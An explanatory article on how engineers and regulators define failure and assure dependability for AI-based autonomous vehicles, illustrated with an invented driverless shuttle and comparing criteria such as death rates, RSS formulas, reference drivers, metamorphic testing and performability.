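# Assuring AI-based autonomous systems when correct service and failure are hard to define

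## Correct service, failure and the difficulty AI components raise

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. It includes several properties that engineers measure separately: reliability (correct service without interruption), availability (readiness for correct service), safety (no catastrophic harm to users or surroundings), integrity and maintainability. The methods for achieving and checking these properties come from fields such as avionics, banking and telephony, where people could usually specify in advance what the computer should do.

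A vehicle that uses a trained component to recognise people does not fit that pattern. Its engineers trained the component on many examples instead of writing a rule for it, so there is often no document they can use to decide whether a given output was right. Without a clear definition of failure, it is hard to count failures and therefore hard to justify trust in the vehicle.

### The classical definitions

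*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary, which goes back to a joint committee of 1980. A system's *function* is what people intend it to do, as described in a functional specification. Its *service* is its behaviour as perceived by its users, which may be people or other machines. Service is *correct* when it implements the function. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

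A *fault* is the cause of an error, and an *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. The failure happens if the error reaches the point where users receive the service. Many errors never do, because redundancy may absorb them, new data may overwrite them, or they may sit in a part of the state that the service never needs. The sequence can repeat in a larger system, where a component's failure counts as a fault and can cause a new error.

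The definition of failure refers to the system's function, not its specification. A system can therefore comply with every line of its specification and still fail, because the specification omitted something or got something wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call such an omission or error a specification fault. They accept that people may recognise the resulting failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable", so somebody has to act as judge.

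*Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security* (Steiner, 2026) describes an accident in October 2025, when a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco ran over and killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. A bystander had just leaned in front of the car to get the cat to move. Few of the neighbours would have called that correct service, regardless of what the car's specification contained about cats.

Other papers define these terms differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models, keeps fault, error and failure but defines a failure as a violation of the service specification, which does not allow for a specification that is itself wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that standards define the three terms inconsistently, and follows an ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary in which the error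 comes first and the fault is its manifestation in software. In that vocabulary a failure is the loss of the ability to perform a required function, or an inability to perform within specified limits, so someone must still have defined what is required.

Real systems do fail, so the 2004 taxonomy also defines dependability more practically as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. In *Dependability Assurance Challenges Posed by 21st Century Trends*, a talk to the International Federation for Information Processing's working group on dependable computing (IFIP Working Group 10.4), Meyer (2023) defined assurance as a methodical way of finding out whether a system meets its dependability requirements in a particular use and environment, under stated assumptions about faults. The means he listed were models (formal methods, analysis, simulation),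 testing (checking outputs against inputs, injecting faults, field trials) and reasoned argument.

The argument usually takes the form of an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), for example, structures its case for systems with learned components as claims, arguments and evidence.

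All of these means depend on a failure criterion, the rule or judgement used to decide whether an observed behaviour is a failure. Without one, a simulation cannot produce a failure rate, and a tester has no basis for marking a test as passed.

### A shuttle and its pedestrian detector

The following example and its numbers are invented. A town runs a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop through its centre at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second. A camera sends 20 frames a second to a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled street images. The detector outputs a box around each pedestrian it finds. A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into moving objects, and a planner brakes when one of those objects is about to enter the shuttle's path.

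The shuttle's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which its designers intend it to operate: on this loop, in daylight, without snow, and at no more than 18 km/h. Any claim about the shuttle's dependability applies only under those conditions.

The chain from fault to failure fits the shuttle as a whole. Suppose the fault is that the training images contained almost nobody under an umbrella. The detector then outputs no box for a woman with an umbrella, so the shuttle's internal picture of the street lacks her, which is the error. The failure occurs when the shuttle does not yield to her at the crossing. The shuttle has clearly failed, but it is harder to justify saying that the detector failed.

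*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, shows that this claim presupposes a "ground truth". It represents a perception task as a function T : X → Y, from inputs such as camera images to outputs such as sets of boxes. T is the ground truth, which a component C : X → Y only approximates. Accordingly, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) counts a misperception wherever C(x) differs from the true output y.

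This definition is clear, but nobody has T, and it is too large to list. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256^10,000 different values, a number with about 24,000 digits. Using a rule instead does not help much. One could define a pedestrian as an arrangement of leg, torso, arm and head, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) objects that this explains one unspecifiable concept by four others. The paper calls this a grounding problem, since the words must at some point be related to pixels.

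Engineers don't have T. They have a finite set of images that people have labelled. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification of the perception component, though not a mathematically precise one. People also disagree about this specification.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of street images, with at least eleven annotators answering each question about each box. In a subset of 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, they found that the original annotators had overlooked between 42 and 683 people. The lower figure counts only people who are at least 40 pixels tall, are outside regions the original annotators had marked "don't care", and have a probability of at least 0.8 under the new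 labels. The higher figure drops the limits on size and region and accepts a probability of 0.5. Both counts use the same images, so the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of criteria.

To reduce the disagreement, they split "What is a pedestrian?" into two easier questions about whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. They then multiplied the resulting probabilities of "human" and of "standing or walking". Under that rule, a man who has fallen in the road is not a pedestrian. The rule makes sense for KITTI, which has a separate class for seated people, but it would be a very bad rule for the shuttle.

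*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, extended the exercise to four datasets and all their classes. KITTI went from 39,597 labelled objects to 63,348. Most of the added labels cover small or doubtful objects and regions that the first annotators skipped by design. Under a stricter count, the number of missing labels falls from 22,710 to 961. The new labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely stable. Old labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but assurance needs the absolute miss rate, which depends on the labels.

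In *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders, agreement between annotators was 0.963 for objects that look large in the image and 0.783 for small ones, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. This pattern is somewhat reassuring because small objects are mostly far away, and disagreement about distant objects matters less for a slow shuttle than for a lorry on a motorway.

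Even if everyone agreed on every label, not every departure from the labels would matter. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the shuttle, which needs 5 metres to stop. That leaves a margin of 3 metres, which the shuttle covers in 0.6 seconds, or twelve frames. If the detector misses one frame and finds her in the next, the shuttle still stops before reaching her. Twelve misses in a row use up the whole margin. The same twelve misses would be harmless if she were walking away behind a railing. In the taxonomy's terms, a missed frame is an error that new data usually overwrites. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) also starts from the observation that not every perception error leads to a collision, and notes that few people had studied which ones do.

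Conversely, a vehicle can crash even when its perception scores well. *EPSM* (2025) describes a vehicle that approaches an intersection, fails to detect one car coming from the left, and collides with it. The F1 score, a common measure that combines missed and false detections, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, which looks like good perception. Counting detection errors can therefore overstate or understate the danger in a scene.

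### Three kinds of missing specification

People often complain that AI "has no specification", and the complaint can mean at least three things.

The shuttle's engineers have examples for the step from pixels to boxes, but no document against which to check a new output. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists among its open challenges how to identify the behaviours that training introduces, so that engineers can add them to the specification or reject them. This reverses the usual order, in which the specification comes before the behaviour.

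A specification can also exist but be vague. For example, "detect pedestrians near the vehicle's path" leaves out wheelchair users if "pedestrian" means a person on foot. *PCICF* (2025) holds that nobody can specify all the combinations for pedestrians, and gives the example of a skateboarder whom a detection algorithm ignores because he moves faster than the walkers in its training data. Annotators face the same vagueness when they label data. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) traces disagreement among annotators to unclear and incomplete guidelines, and quotes a complaint about a taxonomy that left out trams. Better wording resolves some of these problems, but every new definition has its own borderline cases.

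Finally, a system may have a firm specification even when its parts have none. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, practitioners found perception hard to specify, but one could name high-level metrics for the whole driving system, such as safety and traffic comfort. For the shuttle, these might be that it never touches a person and that it stops at an occupied crossing. An observer on the kerb can check both without seeing the camera images, but cannot tell whether the detector, tracker, planner or brakes caused a violation.

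The shuttle has all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. Defining "pedestrian" more precisely will not produce a rule for identifying one from pixels, and listing every requirement for the shuttle will not show which component caused a violation.

### Meyer's question

In *IFIP WG 10.4 Workshop Winter'22*, Pattabiraman, Vieira and Elnozahy (2022) put "No clear notion of correctness" first in their list of ways AI differs from the systems their colleagues knew.

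In a June 2023 talk, John Meyer of the University of Michigan described two trends that make assurance harder. Systems now operate in larger and more complex environments, and they use AI algorithms for which correct service and failure are "elusive if not nonexistent". The second trend raises what he called a conundrum: how does one decide whether an AI system has failed when there is no specification of correct service?

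For the shuttle, "elusive" seems about right and "nonexistent" too strong. Under the 2004 definitions a failure is relative to the function, and the detector plainly has a function even though no one can specify it. When it outputs no box for a woman in full view three metres ahead, it has failed, and no one needs a written specification to see that. The engineers lack a procedure for deciding which of the less obvious outputs are failures before an accident occurs. For a blurred figure forty metres away, there may be no fact about whether an output is a failure.

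Meyer drew five challenges from the two trends. Three concern the environment, since test driving alone would take far too many miles:

- to construct comprehensive environment models, which combine analytical, simulation and AI models and represent reality conservatively;
- to find a way of determining how closely such a model approximates the real world;
- to build these models into integrated methods for assuring that a system satisfies its dependability requirements.

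The twelve missed frames could be fatal or trivial, depending on where the pedestrian was walking, so an error count means little until someone knows which situations the shuttle will meet and how often.

The remaining two concern AI directly. For AI that is part of a system with ordinary service requirements, as in the shuttle, Meyer asked for ways to infer how the AI might contribute to system failures. For an AI system in isolation, he proposed looking for measures that quantify "errant" behaviour without requiring a notion of failure, although the word "errant" seems to imply some standard of correctness. His candidates were uncertainty and performability, his own measure of how well a system performs over a period, and he ended the list with a question mark.

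*Panel on Dependability and Security Challenges*, Di Giandomenico's summary of the session as rapporteur, records a rival idea from the discussion, which was to specify only the AI-based system's unsafe behaviour instead of trying to specify the system precisely. For the shuttle, "never touches a person" is short and checkable, but a shuttle that never leaves its depot also satisfies it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the same conflict in software, where stopping can preserve safety but block completion of the task. A specification of unsafe behaviour can therefore be enough for the safety claim, but reliability and availability still need some account of what good service is.

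The panel also disagreed about whether the training data and training process are part of the system. The answer determines whether the missing umbrellas are a fault inside the shuttle's system or in the environment that produced the system.

The question was still open three years later, in May 2026, when Steiner listed quantitative acceptance criteria for solutions that use AI, and ways to decide whether a solution meets them, as possible tasks for the working group between 2026 and 2030. He credited much of his talk to regular discussions with colleagues, including Meyer and Carl Landwehr, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy.

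## Ways to say what counts as a failure

Meyer asked how anyone can decide that an AI system has failed when there is no specification of correct service. Brian Randell, a co-author of the 2004 taxonomy, returned for years to the question of who decides. Regulators and engineers have proposed at least five kinds of basis for deciding, and the same behaviour can count as a failure on one basis but not on another.

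### A system, its environment and a judge

In *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, Randell (2008) distinguishes a system from its environment, the wider system that it affects and that affects it, and from a "judgemental system", which determines whether something the system did or didn't do was a failure. The judgemental system can be a circuit that detects failures as they happen, a person with a specification, or a court of enquiry that sits months later. Randell included it because engineers can't normally list all of a system's possible failures beforehand, and because the specification, if there is one, is often "part of the problem".

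In *Facing Up to Faults*, Randell (2004) says that a system has failed if another system judges, or could in principle have judged, that it failed. The shuttle has therefore failed if it rolls through an occupied crossing, even if nobody reports it, because a competent observer would have called it a failure. The definition doesn't specify which observer's judgement counts.

Several people and systems could judge whether the shuttle has failed. An on-board monitor flags every hard stop. A transport officer compares the shuttle's logs with the town's contract. A coroner would investigate a death. The people on the crossing, who are part of the shuttle's environment, also have opinions. Morgan (2020), in *Program Specification*, quotes a mailing-list message in which Randell accepted that the environment is sometimes also the judge.

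Suppose that in one month the monitor flags 40 events, the officer 6 and the pedestrians 11, with only 2 events on all three lists. (These numbers are invented, like all the shuttle's numbers.) The shuttle's failure rate then depends on whose list is used. Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the monitor checks comfort and the officer checks compliance with the contract. It becomes a problem when two judges assess the same function and disagree, or when people use one judge's total to support an argument based on another judge's criteria.

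Legal vocabulary makes it easy to mix up the lists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, including passenger vehicles that, like the shuttle, operate in a predefined area. It defines a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour of a component or system because of a fault. When the detector misses a woman under an umbrella, nothing has obviously terminated, because the network is running as trained. The Commission puts missed detections under "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise without system faults, so an inspector could find the shuttle unsafe without recording a failure.

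Judges also change their minds. If the town decides in June that stopping beyond the line counts as a failure, the recordings from February now contain failures that nobody counted in March. Engineers can compare the two halves of the year only if they kept the recordings, not just the verdicts, and can judge them again under the new rule. Even recordings leave gaps, and a diagram in Randell's 2008 talk showed a judge with incomplete evidence of what happened and of what caused what.

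Finally, the judge can fail. If the on-board monitor uses the same camera and similar training data as the detector, it may miss the same woman and report no failure. Randell answered that a higher system may judge the judge, but this starts a regress with no logical end. In practice, institutions end it, for example by agreeing that a coroner's finding stands unless a higher court overturns it. A judge's undetected mistakes also distort any failure rate based on its verdicts.

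### Deaths per hour

The simplest way to judge a system is to count the harm it causes and ignore the AI component. A 2024 report from IFIP Working Group 10.4 quotes a European ceiling of 10^-7 deaths per hour, or one death in ten million hours. Dividing deaths by hours of service gives a rate to compare with that ceiling.

Suppose the town runs ten shuttles for 4,000 hours a year each. At the ceiling, the fleet would cause 0.004 deaths a year, or an average of one every 250 years. A death in the first year would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the true rate is higher, since a fleet exactly at the ceiling has about a 0.4% chance of a death in its first year. A first year without deaths would be almost no evidence that the fleet meets the ceiling.

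This criterion applies to a fleet over a long period, so it cannot be used to judge a single stop, let alone a single camera frame. A near miss does not change the rate. The criterion is still indispensable because it measures what people mostly care about, and using it does not require defining a pedestrian in pixels.

The choice of unit affects how strict a limit is. A ceiling of 10^-7 deaths per hour allows about 5.6 deaths per billion kilometres at 18 km/h, but about 1.1 at 90 km/h. The slower vehicle is therefore allowed five times as many deaths over the same distance, even though it ought to be safer. "Death" also needs a definition. European road statistics, for example, normally include people who die within 30 days of a crash. Someone must also decide whether the shuttle caused the death of a passenger who had a heart attack during a hard stop.

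Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Manufacturers who apply for EU approval submit their own acceptance criteria, along with a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. For the shuttle, that vehicle is presumably a town bus with a professional driver, which may well be harder to match than the average car.

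### Driving rules as formulas

Traffic law already distinguishes good driving from bad, but in phrases such as "safe distance" that a computer can't check. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns several of these phrases into formulas. Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between a vehicle and the one ahead:

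d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle, v_f is the speed of the front vehicle, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at its maximum rate, a, until it responds and then brakes at b, the gentlest braking the rules allow, while the front vehicle brakes at its maximum rate, B. If d is negative, the safe gap is zero.

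Suppose the shuttle follows a delivery van, both at 5 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and a = 1, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The terms are 2.5 + 0.125 + 3.025 − 1.56, which gives a safe gap of about 4.1 metres. For a stationary object in the road, the last term is zero and the safe gap is 5.65 metres. This is more than the shuttle's actual stopping distance of 5 metres because the formula allows for acceleration during the response time.

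When the gap is too small, RSS requires a proper response, which here means braking at b or harder after the response time. A vehicle that responds properly is not to blame for a collision. The paper proves that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules and the assumed limits hold.

The proof depends on limits that people have to choose. If the town sets b at 2.5 instead of 5 so that the shuttle brakes more gently for standing passengers, the safe gap behind the van grows from 4.1 to 7.1 metres. A shuttle 5 metres behind the van, which complied before the change, would then be following too closely. RSS makes this choice visible, which is an improvement on requiring only a "safe distance".

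A more serious difficulty is that the formula needs the true positions of everyone nearby, but the shuttle has only its AI detector's estimates. If the detector misses the woman with the umbrella, the shuttle computes its safe gap for an empty road and finds no violation, even when it is too close to her. RSS can therefore be used to judge failure only by someone with a better source of positions than the shuttle's. It also separates blame from harm, so a shuttle can follow every rule and still hit a child who runs out from behind a wall.

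Rules also conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking them. Each rule in a rulebook gives a whole course of driving a score, which is zero if the vehicle kept the rule and higher the worse the violation. These scores can also serve as graded measures of performance. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One course of driving is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

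When a parked van blocks the shuttle's lane, the shuttle can cross the solid centre line or wait. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule to make progress, waiting is always better, however long the delay and however small the crossing. Designers can add a higher-ranked rule against very long delays, but they then have to decide how long a delay must be to break it.

A rulebook ranks ways of driving without defining which ones are failures. To identify a failure, a judge has to add a criterion such as "the shuttle failed if it drove one way when a better way was available", and must then know what else the shuttle could have done. Writing the order may be harder than applying it, because the town has to specify how much inconvenience it will accept to avoid a small risk.

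### A careful human driver

Regulators have used human drivers as the standard because people already more or less trust them. The new UN rules forbid unreasonable safety risk and require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls this a central principle of the draft that a UN working party agreed in January 2026.

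As of early October 2026, these rules are not yet in force. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved them on 24 June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that they take effect in January 2027. But the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and almost four months of that period remain. If adopted, the regulation will cover passenger vehicles of every size, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, so it would apply to the shuttle.

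A companion text under another treaty takes effect through each country's own rule-making. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley (2026), explains that this text relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. Somebody therefore has to work out how good a competent and careful driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the UK proposed on 31 May that the official guidance should ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard. The same document summarises another working paper, which treats the driver as a general comparator and allows approaches based on a reference driver, on behaviour, or on a mixture, with none presumed better. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in late September the UK pointed to requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a specific provision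 for assessing them.

A reference driver is a model of a human driver that engineers run through a scenario to compare the result with what the vehicle did. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes such a model. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g. At 5 metres per second, that driver travels about 5.8 metres before braking starts and needs about 8.8 metres in total to stop. The shuttle needs 5 metres, so it appears to perform better than a human by this comparison.

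The comparison is unfair to people because the model describes a driver who reacts to a car cutting in, while a bus driver passing a crowded pavement has probably already slowed down and put a foot over the brake. A behaviour-based approach is meant to capture this anticipation by describing what careful drivers do, such as slowing for someone waiting at the kerb, but its results depend on who writes the description.

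A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are included. Crash statistics cover drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they describe a country's actual drivers rather than competent and careful ones. The working paper therefore calls for proper selection, processing and interpretation of data on driver populations. Even if the crash totals match, the shuttle may make different mistakes from a human driver. It will never hit someone while reading a text message, but it might overlook a woman because she is holding an umbrella, which hardly any sober driver would do.

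A human can also set the standard for the detector alone. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) required that a change in an image should not affect a vision component's decision if it doesn't affect a human's. They ran recognition experiments with about 2,000 participants and eight kinds of image change to find out what changes people tolerate, then used the results to set thresholds for testing 13 image classifiers. One class of requirement is that the component's answers stay correct under tolerable changes, and another is only that they stay the same. Testers need labelled images only to check the first.

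For the shuttle, engineers could gradually blur a street image, find the level at which people begin to miss the pedestrian, and count it as a failure if the detector stops detecting her at a lower level. This is one of the few criteria that apply directly to pixels. But it covers only the changes someone has listed, and a detector that missed the pedestrian in the original image can still fully meet the requirement that its answers stay the same.

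### Relations between outputs

Software testers have long dealt with programs whose correct output they don't know, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. One remedy is a partial specification, which rules out some outputs without identifying the right one. For example, it could reject any pedestrian detected as six metres tall. It could also reject a track that jumps ten metres between the shuttle's frames, because someone running at 5 metres per second moves only 25 centimetres in that time.

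A *metamorphic relation* constrains how the output may change when the tester changes the input. The textbook example is a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 but does know that it equals the sine of π − 1.234, so if the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong. In the notation of the previous section, the tester changes an image x into t(x) and checks that C(x) and C(t(x)) satisfy the required relation. The tester can do this without the ground truth T, which nobody has.

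Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, applied metamorphic testing to the laser-scanner perception in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They added random points to a scan, outside the area that mattered for driving. These points should never make an obstacle inside the area disappear, so the test could reveal a failure without anyone labelling the obstacles. The software lost obstacles in 2.7% of 1,000 tests with 10 extra points, and in 33.5% with 1,000 extra points.

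The shuttle's engineers could mirror an image and expect the detector's boxes to be mirrored too, or paint an umbrella into it and expect the detector to find the same people. If the outputs violate the expected relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. Passing shows less, because a detector that never outputs any boxes satisfies the mirror relation on every image. Relations can also be false in ways that are easy to miss. Darkening an image far enough makes the pedestrian invisible, so someone has to decide how dark is too dark. The human experiments can help set that limit, and the requirement for unchanged answers is itself a metamorphic relation with a threshold taken from people.

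### Reviewers after the event

When nobody can write down the criterion for failure, a few reviewers can still look at a recording and, with some guidelines, give a verdict on each event. They can use everything they know about streets, including things they would never have thought to put in a specification. The neighbours judged the car that killed KitKat this way.

Reviewers will disagree, as the annotators of KITTI and MicroVision did over far simpler questions. Suppose two reviewers watch 1,000 clips of the shuttle and each marks 20 as failures, but they have only 10 of those clips in common. They agree on 98% of all the clips, yet Cohen's kappa is only 0.49. The failure count is 10 if both must mark a clip and 30 if one is enough. High overall agreement is nearly automatic when failures are rare, so any claim about the shuttle should include the agreement on clips that at least one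 reviewer marked.

Reviewers may also judge the same behavior differently once they know the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated a medical decision as worse when they learned that it had turned out badly, even though the decision-maker had the same information in either case. A reviewer who sees the shuttle stop safely will probably forgive a late detection that would seem inexcusable after a collision. The town could end each clip just before the outcome, which would reduce the bias but also remove some of the evidence.

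### Sufficient correctness

All five approaches leave something to judgement. In the keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026), a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this problem predates AI. People write software to meet a need in the world. They state the need as a requirement, translate the requirement into a specification for the machine, and write code to match. Correctness in the textbook sense covers only the match between specification and code. Users want fitness for purpose, which means that the working system meets the original need, and much of the knowledge this depends on is tacit.

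Her best example, which she simplifies from a 1986 paper by Nancy Leveson, is a chemical reactor under computer control. The software was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers took "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated. Proving that the code matched its specification would not have prevented this.

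Shaw therefore proposes "sufficient correctness". Developers should choose the properties that matter for a given purpose, decide how much confidence each one needs, and look for the most cost-effective way to get that evidence. The required confidence should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because there may be nobody to notice a problem and step in. The driverless shuttle is highly automated and its failures could have serious consequences, so it requires high confidence.

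She suggests replacing a complete specification with a "credential", a set of entries that each contain an attribute, a value, a degree of credibility and a source. The shuttle's credential might contain a required miss rate for pedestrians within ten metres, a lower rate measured on a test track (high credibility), and a reviewer's doubts about how the shuttle handles umbrellas (low credibility). Entries can contradict each other, and engineers can add more as they learn.

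Conventional software systems mostly had no clear-cut criterion for failure as a whole, and Shaw's reactor is a strong example, but their parts often did. A sorting routine either returns the list in order or it doesn't, and engineers could check thousands of such parts exactly and save their judgement for the whole system. The detector is a part that has no exact check. Shaw accepts a difference of this kind, since she holds that the statistical basis of machine learning can't support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs.

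She also leaves open who decides what is sufficient. She treats how to select assurance techniques as an open problem, and a manufacturer that sets the level of confidence for its own product has an obvious interest in the answer. Randell's judge is therefore still needed, and should probably be someone other than the manufacturer.

### One stop at a crossing

A woman with an umbrella waits at the kerb by a crossing. The detector misses her, and the shuttle continues at 5 metres per second. She steps into its path 8 metres ahead. The detector misses her for six more frames, or 0.3 seconds, while the shuttle travels 1.5 metres. Then she tilts the umbrella, the detector finds her, and the shuttle brakes. It stops in its usual 5 metres, which leaves it 1.5 metres short of her and half a metre past the stop line, 2 metres from where she stands.

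| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per hour | None | A single harmless stop leaves the rate of deaths almost unchanged |
| RSS safe distance | Pass | The gap falls below 5.65 metres after 0.47 seconds, so braking must start by 0.97 seconds; it starts at 0.8 |
| Rulebook | Fail | Braking 0.3 seconds earlier, just as hard, would have kept the shuttle behind the line |
| Reference driver | Pass | The driver model from Regulation No. 157 would have hit her at about 12 km/h |
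| Careful behaviour | Fail | A careful driver slows for someone waiting at the kerb |
| Human tolerance of image changes | None | Tests with blur and brightness don't cover umbrellas |
| Metamorphic relation | Fail | When engineers paint out the umbrella, the missing box appears |
| Reviewers | Split | One accepts the stop, and the other calls it a near miss |

The two human-driver rows have opposite verdicts under the same legal standard. Under the proposed guidance, a manufacturer could use either approach if it explains its choice. The verdict could therefore depend on whether the manufacturer must commit to an approach before the shuttle reaches the crossing or can choose one after watching the recording.

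## Measures that do not depend on a definition of failure

People disagree about whether the stop at the crossing was a failure because they apply different criteria. An engineer can avoid classifying the stop as a success or failure by measuring something that varies by degree, such as how well a trip went, how confident the detector was, how much margin the shuttle had, or how stable the detector's output was. Meyer suggested performability and uncertainty for this purpose. Most such measures still need someone to supply a label, rule or weight, which can depend on a judgement about what counts as failure.

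### Levels of accomplishment

Meyer developed performability in the 1970s while evaluating aircraft control computers that NASA had commissioned. After a fault, such a computer could drop its least critical tasks and carry on with the rest, so it gave less than full service without having failed.

*Performability* (Meyer, 1992) uses a telephone network to show how performance and reliability measures can both miss the effect of a fault. A performance measure might give the fraction of calls the network handles while all its equipment works. A reliability measure might give the probability that the fraction of calls handled never drops below a required threshold. If a fault loses some calls but the fraction stays above the threshold, neither measure reflects the loss, because the first assumes working equipment and the second counts only drops below the threshold.

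Meyer's remedy is to treat the performance of a system over a period as a random variable Y, which takes values in a set of "accomplishment levels". The performability of the system is the probability that it ends up in any chosen set B of those levels:

Perf(B) = P[Y ∈ B]

If there are only two levels, success and failure, Perf({success}) is ordinary reliability. With more levels, the formula doesn't require deciding which ones are failures.

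To calculate these probabilities, engineers need a *base model*, a random process that describes the state of the system and its environment at each moment. They also need a *capability function*, which assigns a level to every possible history of states. Meyer's *Models and Techniques for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Aircraft Computing Systems* (1978) applies the method to SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer, on a transoceanic flight. For each level, the analysts found all the histories that lead to it, then used the base model to calculate how probable those histories were. They did much of the first step by hand and made errors that were hard to locate.

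For the shuttle, the period could be one trip round the loop. A state would record the positions of the shuttle and the people around it, the detector's output and what the brakes are doing. The engineers then classify each trip by the worst thing that happened on it. The table gives invented probabilities for two versions of the shuttle's software, along with two sets of rewards.

| Level | Version A | Version B | Reward, first set | Reward, second set |
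|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trip | 0.970 | 0.950 | 1 | 1 |
| Needless hard braking | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stop with a call for remote help | 0.0049 | 0.00499 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Contact with a person | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0 | −100 |

Version A gives more smooth trips. Version B brakes needlessly almost twice as often, but it touches a person on one trip in 100,000, compared with one in 10,000 for version A. If a trip takes twenty minutes, the town's ten shuttles make 120,000 trips a year, so version A would touch a person about twelve times a year and version B about once.

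If one version were at least as likely as the other to reach each level or better, anyone who agreed on the order of the levels would consider it at least as good. Here version A is more likely to give a smooth trip and version B is more likely to avoid contact, so the order isn't enough to choose between them, and the town has to say how much worse one level is than another.

It can do that by giving each level a reward r and calculating the expected reward:

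E[r(Y)] = Σ r(a) · Perf({a}), summed over all levels a

With the first set of rewards, version A scores 0.99196 and version B scores 0.98800, so A looks better. The second set changes only the reward for contact, from 0 to −100. Version A then scores 0.98196 and version B scores 0.98700, so B looks better.

The two versions tie when the reward for contact is about −44. At that value, one contact is as bad as about 225 needless hard stops. Under the first set of rewards it was only as bad as five, a ratio hardly anyone would defend if it were stated that way. The town could not determine the right ratio from trip data, however much it collected. Choosing the rewards therefore reintroduces a failure criterion, though a graded one, because whoever sets the reward for contact at −100 has decided that contact matters most.

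Meyer met this problem early. His group first planned a measure of "effectiveness" that attached a worth to each level, but in late 1976 they decided to separate the probabilities from the worths. This was sensible because the town and its insurer can disagree about rewards and still use the same four probabilities. However, somebody must still supply the rewards before anyone can choose between A and B.

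The definitions of the levels also involve judgement. Hard braking is "needless" only if nobody was about to enter the shuttle's path, and the shuttle's own log can't establish that when the detector is in doubt. The levels describe only what happened, so a trip counts as smooth even if the detector misses a woman who is about to step off the kerb but changes her mind.

In the 1980s, researchers attached rewards to states instead of levels. If r(q) is the rate at which a system earns reward in state q, then the total it earns by time t, and the expected value of that total, are:

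Y_t = ∫₀ᵗ r(X_s) ds

E[Y_t] = ∫₀ᵗ Σ_q r(q) · P[X_s = q] ds

where X_s is the state at time s. This form suits anything that builds up during a trip, such as minutes of comfortable travel. Contact is an event with no duration to speak of, so an engineer would give it a one-off penalty at the moment it happens, which Meyer calls a reward impulse.

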